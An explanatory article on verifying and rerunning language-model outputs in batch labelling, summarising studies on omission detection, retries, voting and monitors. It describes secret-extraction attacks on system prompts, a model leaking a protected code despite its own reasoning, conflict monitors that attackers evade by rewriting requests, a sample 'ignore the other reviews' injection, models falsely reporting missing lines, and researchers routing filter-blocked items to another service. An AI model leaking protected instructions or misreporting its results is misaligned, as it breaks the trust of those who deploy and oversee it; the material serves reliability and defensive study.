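
Claude Sonnet 4's near-perfect results on poems and numbers came partly from how the researchers ran the test. The first full run had what the paper calls "instruction-collapse failures on long-context prompts". The researchers then reran the test in chunks of 80 rows, checked the number of rows and the order of their identifiers, and repeated the chunks that failed. The F1 score for all lines together rose from 71.3 to 96.1 with the original prompts and from 58.6 to 91.6 with the more general ones. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the smaller chunks or the reruns.

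Checking row counts and identifiers could not reveal Claude Sonnet 4's false reports on code changes, because each test example still had an answer in the right place. On average, about four lines were missing from each code change, but the model reported 13 with the original prompts and 26 with the general ones. It found at least 92% of the missing lines either way, along with thousands of lines that were not missing. A program could have caught these false reports by testing whether each reported line was in the original and absent from the edited version.

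Evidence on newer models is limited. The AbsenceBench website still lists the original 2025 models at the top of its leaderboard.

### One question per fact

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in models that check clinical notes. They took accurate notes of medical consultations and made copies with one fact removed, or with something added or altered. A model then judged each note against the consultation transcript.

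The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, all using the same GPT model. When a note contained added or altered content, the judge scored it below the accurate version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For missing facts, the rate fell to between 50% and 63%, where 50% is chance. Asking whether anything important was missing did not help much. When the judge answered yes or no, it rejected 40% to 42% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of accurate ones.

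Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking whether each one was in the note worked better. This raised the score for missing facts to 79% on a held-out part of the data. Giving the judge a similar list but asking for one overall score raised the missing-facts score only from 57% to 63%. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking about each fact separately.

How the answers are combined also affects how many incomplete notes are detected. With about 38 facts per note, one missing fact hardly changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, averaging the answers detected 7.6% of the notes that were missing a fact, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact detected 20.6%.

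Even the best methods missed most omissions. Across all the notes, checking each fact found 24.6% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate ones. A prompt that had the model list and check the facts in one call, and let it reason, found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods did very badly when the missing fact was also mentioned elsewhere in the note.

Batch labelling makes this checking much easier because the list of things to check already exists. Code should look up the identifiers, since it can do so without error and a model may not. If a model checks the labels, it should answer a separate question about each one, such as whether "positive" is right for this review, and the program should act on each answer. This takes about as much computation as labelling the reviews again, and the same model may misread the same sarcastic review both times.

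### Checking whether an answer follows the instructions

Models are often much better at noticing a violation that is visible in the text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) studied what happens when two instructions conflict. Models are supposed to prioritize the system prompt, then the user, then earlier conversation, then text from tools. This can also matter in a batch of reviews if one of them contains an instruction such as "ignore the other reviews".

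The researchers used the models' written reasoning to sort failures into three types:

- *Identification failure*: the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- *Conflict resolution failure*: the reasoning includes the relevant instructions but gives priority to the wrong one.
- *Realization failure*: the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the answer breaks the rule anyway.

In one realization failure, the system prompt contained a secret code and prohibited revealing it. The user asked for the system prompt's instructions as pseudocode. The model correctly reasoned that the answer must not contain the secret code, but its pseudocode included it.

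Kariyappa and Suh put zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the conflicting instructions. At each length, they tested 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts or capital letters, and 1,860 over safety, such as attempts to extract a secret. Failures generally became more common as the conversations grew longer.

The type of failure changed too. On the rule conflicts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly resolved the conflict wrongly with no exchanges in between. With more exchanges, it increasingly failed to identify the system instruction at all. Gemma-4-31B shifted in the same direction but failed much less often. This fits the idea that long inputs weaken instructions, although another model diagnosed the failures, and written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model does.

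The pattern was different for safety conflicts. Qwen3.6 mostly resolved them wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reached the right decision and then broke the rule in its answer. Making the instruction easier to find would not fix either problem.

In a small test with Gemma-4, the system prompt required English and the user later asked for French. The share of answers in English fell from 61.7% after one unrelated exchange to zero after eight. When asked directly, the model still detected both the conflict and the violation almost perfectly at every length.

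Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors, both of which run on the same model as the main task:

- The *input monitor* looks for a conflict while the model is already writing its answer. If it finds one, the software discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again.
- The *output monitor* reads the finished draft. If the draft breaks a rule, the model rewrites it using the monitor's feedback.

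The table shows how often each monitor detected a real conflict in the longest conversations, with false warnings on harmless requests in brackets.

| Model | Rules, input monitor | Rules, output monitor | Safety, input monitor | Safety, output monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.6% (0.2%) | 97.6% (0%) | 96.1% (0.1%) | 94.0% (0%) |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.4% (2.4%) | 96.7% (0%) | 93.0% (0.1%) | 90.9% (0%) |
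| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% (12.2%) | 88.7% (13.9%) | 79.3% (0.4%) | 73.5% (20.8%) |

The output monitor reduced failures on the rule conflicts by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. The input monitor helped less because it has no access to the answer and so can't detect a realization failure. Even a fixed reminder to follow the higher-priority instruction reduced these failures sharply. The output monitor was slower, however. For Gemma-4, it increased the median response time by 48%, from 46.8 to 69.4 seconds, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

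On the safety conflicts, the monitors usually helped or made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still failed often because its monitor accepted refusals that quoted the secret phrase. A program that searched for the phrase would have caught these failures.

The monitors were also weaker against an attacker that kept rewriting its request. The input monitor reduced successful attacks by 56% for Gemma-4 and 45% for GPT-5.3, and the output monitor reduced them by 49% and 30%, respectively. The input monitor had detected almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so in those cases the model broke the rule despite a warning.

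In the running example, code can check the label and format with less compute than a monitor. A monitor is more useful for rules that require reading the text, such as an instruction to ignore complaints about delivery when judging the product.

### Asking about problems in advance

Some failures go unreported because nothing in the task prompts the model to mention them. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, studied this in agents that prepare raw data for analysis. In one example, a file lists all the members of a stock index in a single cell for each date. An agent that reads only the first company in each cell would produce a normal-looking table that tracks one company instead of the whole index.

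Their benchmark has 33 tasks based on ten groups of datasets. It scores whether the data is correct and, separately, whether the agent mentions the problems hidden in it. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own and then with a fixed procedure in four steps:

1. *Plan*: the model reads the task and writes down the goals, the likely input files and the topics that the answer should cover.
2. *Run*: the agent does the work with this plan in its prompt.
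3. *Verify*: the model reviews the answer, and a program checks the format of the files.
4. *Resolve*: if the answer fails, the agent tries again with corrections or flags the task for a person.

With this procedure, the share of relevant problems that Haiku mentioned rose from 74% to 90%. It rose both when the prompt named the problem (from 76% to 93%) and when it didn't (from 57% to 74%). Haiku could evidently recognise many of the problems it had left out before. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 85% without the procedure, at about four times the price per task.

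Its average score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90 out of 1. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute the gain to these sources:

| Source | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Planning | +0.103 |
| Accepting answers with a harmless formatting error | +0.087 |
| Verifying and retrying | +0.011 |
| Tasks that got worse | −0.019 |

The formatting error was an extra layer of structure around an otherwise acceptable answer, and it spoiled 22 of 147 runs by Haiku on its own. The researchers estimate that fixing it accounts for between 14% and 71% of the total gain. The range is wide because they could rescore only some of the affected runs. Verifying and retrying clearly helped least. The model reviewed the finished answer without running any tests on the data, so it had little new evidence to help it find mistakes.

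The study used keyword searches to determine whether an agent had mentioned a problem, which may have favored agents that wrote more about possible problems. The procedure did not help GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which often failed to finish the tasks. Some problems also remained hard to notice. On their own, Haiku and Sonnet missed only 1 of 38 unit-conversion problems, but they missed 36 of 37 cases in which the documentation described the wrong data format.

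For batch labelling, the cheapest way to apply this is to add a field for problems to each line and give examples in the instruction, such as an empty review, a review of the wrong product or praise that may be sarcastic:

```
412 | The zip broke after | negative | none
413 | Great, another charger that | positive | possible sarcasm
```

A program can then collect the flagged rows for a person to read. If some of the planted rows have known problems, they also show how often the model wrongly leaves the field at "none".

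## Rerunning the rows that fail

The checks produce a list of failed row numbers, with a reason for each failure. Sending those rows to a model again usually fixes slips, but it doesn't help with rows that fail every time. It also doesn't correct wrong labels that passed the checks, because those rows aren't sent again.

### The arithmetic for 1,000 rows

Suppose the following happens in the running example:

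- 3% of the rows fail visibly and at random, for instance because the model skipped them. They have the same 3% chance of failing on each new try.
- 0.5% fail visibly every time, perhaps because the review is empty or a content filter blocks it.
- 2% have a wrong label, and the checks catch 30% of those.

The 30% is a guess, roughly in line with the best methods for checking clinical notes in Fox and colleagues' study. The table assumes that a rerun corrects every wrong label a check catches and adds no new mistakes.

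| Faulty rows | First pass | After one rerun | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random visible failures | 30 | 0.9 | 0.03 | almost 0 |
| Visible failures that always recur | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong labels that a check catches | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong labels that pass every check | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 55 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

The first rerun removes 35 faulty rows, the second removes about one, and the third removes almost none. A person can deal with the five visible failures in a few minutes. The other 14 faulty rows look like correct ones, and only a better check would find them.

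### Repeating the same call

The simplest rerun sends the same prompt again. This makes sense after a dropped connection or a server error, when the model never finished its answer. Otherwise the result depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a guide to combining language models with fixed rules, warns that a model then gives the same reply to the same input, so the program has to change the input.

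Plain repetition achieved little in the multi-instance study. Chen and colleagues ran three retries at temperature zero, and nearly 30% of the outputs for 2,000 items were still unreadable. If the four tries had been independent, each would have needed a failure rate of about 74% to leave 30% unreadable (0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30). More likely, most batches that failed once failed again in the same way.

In their later study of item order, Chen and colleagues allowed three attempts in total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still gave no valid answer in 89% of runs and MiniMax M2.7 in 95%, often because they used up their 20,000 output tokens. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed this way in 34% of runs, but its share of invalid answers fell substantially after the researchers raised its limit to 100,000 tokens.

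These results show that a large batch can keep failing when the same call is repeated. Neither study retried a failed batch at a smaller size, so the results don't show how well smaller batches would have done. The retries also covered only unreadable answers, so a readable but wrong total was kept.

### Matching the rerun to the failure

| What went wrong | What to change |
|---|---|
| The connection or server failed | nothing |
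| The answer hit its length limit | raise the limit or send fewer rows |
| A few rows are missing or malformed | send only those rows |
| Labels have shifted | send every row after the slip, in smaller chunks |
| The whole chunk is unreadable or refused | halve the chunk |
| A row fails even when sent alone | use another model, then a person |

The program should keep the rows that pass and rerun only those that fail, which takes much less compute than repeating whole chunks. If 3% of rows fail at random, a chunk of 50 has a 78% chance of containing at least one failure. About 16 of the 20 chunks would need repeating, and most of the repeats would contain a new failure. Getting all 50 rows right in the same answer would take an average of 4.6 calls per chunk.

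*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reran missing or malformed answers and matched batched outputs to problems by identifier instead of position. When Claude's answers hit the length limit, *GEMS-RAG* (2026), a system for answering questions about engineering standards, raised the limit from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 and tried once more.

Halving works best when one row makes a whole chunk fail. Suppose a single review makes the model refuse a chunk of 50. The program sends two chunks of 25, and only the one with that review fails. It keeps halving the chunk that fails, and after at most six splits and 12 calls, it has isolated the review and has labels for the other 49. Sending all 50 reviews separately would use about the same number of input tokens but take 50 calls.

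Changing the order of the rows can fix a row whose failure depended on its neighbours or position, like the Song of Songs question described earlier, but it won't fix a batch that is too large.

### Whether to explain the failure

A rerun can also include the reason for the rejection. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a small model in a phone app that had to supply words of a given length. The model followed the rule much more often when the new prompt stated that its previous word had seven letters instead of five. Without a list of rejected words, it often repeated the same word.

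*Failing to Explore* (2026) reports the opposite for models that search for answers by sending queries. Silent retries worked better because models shown an invalid query often repeated it. This fits the evidence that models continue patterns in their context, including their own mistakes.

The form of the feedback may explain part of the disagreement. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested two models on text adventure games. With only a raw error message, results were no better after eight calls than after four. When the message gave the error's location, the value found and the value expected, Llama kept improving up to six calls. A sensible compromise is to start a new call that states the broken rule precisely but leaves out the rejected answer.

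For batch labelling, explaining only format errors is safest. If the program reports that "positive" was the wrong label, only "negative" is left, and the model can switch to it without reading the review any more carefully.

An output can also have a second fault that the error message doesn't mention. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) studied 3,997 outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models that had to follow a strict JSON format. The most common failure was a code fence, a line of three backticks before the JSON. Only 48% of the 681 fenced outputs were valid once the fence was removed. Most of the rest had a field that was too long, which the original error message hadn't reported.

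A pipeline therefore needs fewer calls if its code removes harmless wrapping, runs every check on what remains and reports all the faults together. Verma recommends better feedback of this kind but did not test it. The potential saving depends on the model. On a three-step task, Claude Opus 4.8 needed an average of 3.04 calls, including retries, while Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 7.96.

Rewriting the instruction to fix the failed rows is riskier. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026), GPT-4o mini decided whether two shop listings described the same product. A revised prompt corrected 28 of 67 earlier errors and got only one of 50 previously correct answers wrong. But across all 2,194 pairs, it lowered the F1 score from 0.948 to 0.914. A prompt written for the failures should be used only on those rows unless it has first been tested on the whole sample.

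### A loop that stops

The loop below changes something at each step and runs each step only once:

```
failed = rows that did not pass, with reasons
if failed contains more than 10% of all rows:
    stop and inspect the prompt and the checks
for step in
        same model, 10 rows per call
        same model, 1 row per call
        another model, 1 row per call:
    for row, answer in rerun(failed, step):
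        save answer in the log
        if answer passes every check:
            accept answer
            remove row from failed
    if failed is empty:
        finish
send the remaining rows to a person
```

The 10% limit exists because a high failure rate usually points to an unclear instruction or a faulty check, and rerunning rows would waste money in either case. A retry loop should also stop when a rejected answer comes back unchanged, as *Hybrid AI Patterns* recommends.

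In the 1,000-row example, 41 rows enter the loop. About six remain after the first step and five after the second. If the other model also fails on the remaining five, the loop has made 16 extra calls and used 7% more input tokens, and those five rows go to a person.

*WorkflowPerturb* (2026) used a similar ladder of fallbacks to create altered versions of written workflows. In the group where the model had to remove steps, 2,634 of 14,919 versions failed an automatic check on the first pass. The researchers worked through the fallbacks, ending with o3-mini and feedback on the errors, until four versions were left, which they corrected by hand. In another group, a content filter blocked the last 21 versions, so the researchers sent them through a different service, which worked.

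### A million steps without an error

Voting across repeated calls can also correct errors that no check detects. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method with GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

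The MAKER system makes a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. The program discards any answer that has the wrong format or exceeds 750 tokens, and keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. MAKER completed all the moves without a mistake.

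Suppose each vote is right with probability p, all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, and voting stops when one answer leads by k. The correct answer then wins with probability

P(correct answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The formula comes from pairing each sequence of votes that the correct answer wins with the sequence made by swapping its right and wrong votes, which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every pair. Meyerson and colleagues apply the formula only when p is above 0.5, since otherwise a larger lead doesn't help the correct answer.

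With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the correct answer wins 99.86% of the time. On 1,000 rows, voting would reduce the expected number of errors from 100 to 1.4, using about 3.7 votes per row.

The effect is even stronger when single answers are already good. If each vote is wrong once in a thousand times, which is roughly the rate for MAKER's shorter answers, these are the chances of a perfect solution:

| Required lead | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
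|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

Discarding suspicious answers mattered because errors were not quite random. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. When the program repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves. Over half of Verma's fenced outputs had another fault, which also suggests that broken format is a warning sign. But MAKER lost only one move when it discarded an answer, whereas discarding a chunk of 50 reviews loses 50 labels, so it is better to rerun just the suspicious rows.

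### Why labels are harder than puzzle moves

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Its rules determine one correct move at each step, and the researchers supplied the strategy. They could compare any answer with the known solution, so they measured the error rate before deciding how large a lead to require. In two trial runs on 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong both times. The model's errors were mostly due to chance, and retrying usually avoided them.

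A sarcastic review can mislead the model every time. The formula uses a single value of p, and an average accuracy can hide such rows. Both cases below start with 90% accuracy and 100 wrong labels, and both require a lead of three votes:

| Accuracy of a single vote | Wrong before voting | Wrong after voting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 1,000 rows | 100 | 1.4 |
| 97% on 900 rows, 27% on 100 rows | 100 | 95 |

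In the second case, voting fixes almost all the easy rows and makes the hard ones worse. *DIANOIA* (2026), a study of systems with several models, also describes how majority voting amplifies errors when the success rate is below one half. Known rules don't always prevent this either. In *LEAD* (2026), o4-mini solved a jumping-checkers puzzle with 32 votes per step, but how reliably it could carry out a single move still limited its accuracy.

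Labelling is more forgiving than the puzzle in one respect, because a wrong label affects only its own row, while a wrong move passes a wrong position to the next call.

### When one model votes several times

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repeated votes actually add. Seven open models judged ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. The researchers calculated the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as N real ones:

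N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same item. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten votes were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent votes. Adding more votes would hardly help, because N_eff, the equivalent number of independent votes, can never exceed 1/ρ.

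In their simulation, a single vote was right about 86% of the time. A majority of ten was right 99.6% of the time when votes were independent, 88.5% when their correlation was 0.5, and no more often than a single vote when it was 0.9.

The product-matching task is closer to labelling reviews. Shrestha ran 200 pairs five times each at a temperature of 0.7, and GPT-4o mini gave the same answer all five times for 99% of the pairs. Taking the majority vote cost five times as much and raised the F1 score from 0.969 to 0.974, about the gain from one more correct pair.

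Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question on hard science questions and competition mathematics. In one set of results on the science questions, models gave strongly consistent answers on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Film and product reviews are much easier, but the rows that remain wrong after checking are likely to be the hard ones.

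### When different models vote

Using several models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two further datasets, the best single model beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

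Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so these figures probably overstate the problem for clear-cut reviews. But the correlation appears across many models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a good model with another good one therefore offers less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

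Voting also cannot recover a question that every model gets wrong, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out. Across 67 models, it found such questions in open-ended mathematics and coding, but almost none in multiple-choice tests. With only two labels, at least one model will nearly always be right, if only by luck, but the user still has to know which one.

Disagreement between models is more useful for finding doubtful rows than for settling them. Kohli's nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed, but on the other pairs the majority was right only about 63% of the time. A user could have a second model label every row and send the rows where the two differ to a person. This would find some of the 14 wrong labels that pass every check, but it would miss those that both models get wrong.

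### Passing the check without being right

Rerunning until a check passes has a danger of its own. Each new try is another chance for a wrong answer to get through. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and the check accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. If the program makes up to N independent tries and keeps the first accepted answer, that answer exists and is right with probability

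S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

where a = τp is the chance that a try is right and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. More tries make it likelier that some answer passes, but the share of accepted answers that are right stays at a/s.

Take a hard review that the model labels correctly only 5% of the time, and a good check that accepts every right label and catches 90% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to this row:

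| Maximum tries | Right label accepted | Wrong label accepted | Still marked as failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| 10 | 27% | 52% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 34% | 66% | 0% |

If the program stops after one try, it will probably send the row to a person, but with ten tries it will more likely than not accept a wrong label without flagging the error.

Real tries are not independent, which slows the process but doesn't remove the limit. Iyengar notes that Llama 3 8B solves 27% of competition mathematics problems on an average try. If all problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma 7B struggled with many of the same problems.

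Adding judges may not help. A third of the wrong answers in one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight model judges. Iyengar shows that a majority vote is less precise than a single judge when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened on the mathematics test, but not on a set of hard science questions.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the same selection effect in programming. Models rewrote code until it passed a small set of tests, and the researchers then ran a much larger set. Problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and their accepted solutions were more likely to be wrong. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for extra attempts, and for weak models it could be zero.

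Most of the checks in the running example carry less of this risk. If a row number is missing, for instance, a rerun that supplies it fixes a real fault. The risk is greatest when another model judges the labels, because the reruns then select for labels that the judge tends to accept. A single rejection by such a judge is a good reason to have a person read the row.

*GEMS-RAG* prevented much of this selection by rerunning records only after technical faults, such as provider errors or corrupted output, and never because an answer was wrong or had a low score. The researchers kept the first valid answer and the record of the original failure. In batch labelling, that record also shows which accepted rows needed several tries, and these are the ones most worth reading by hand.
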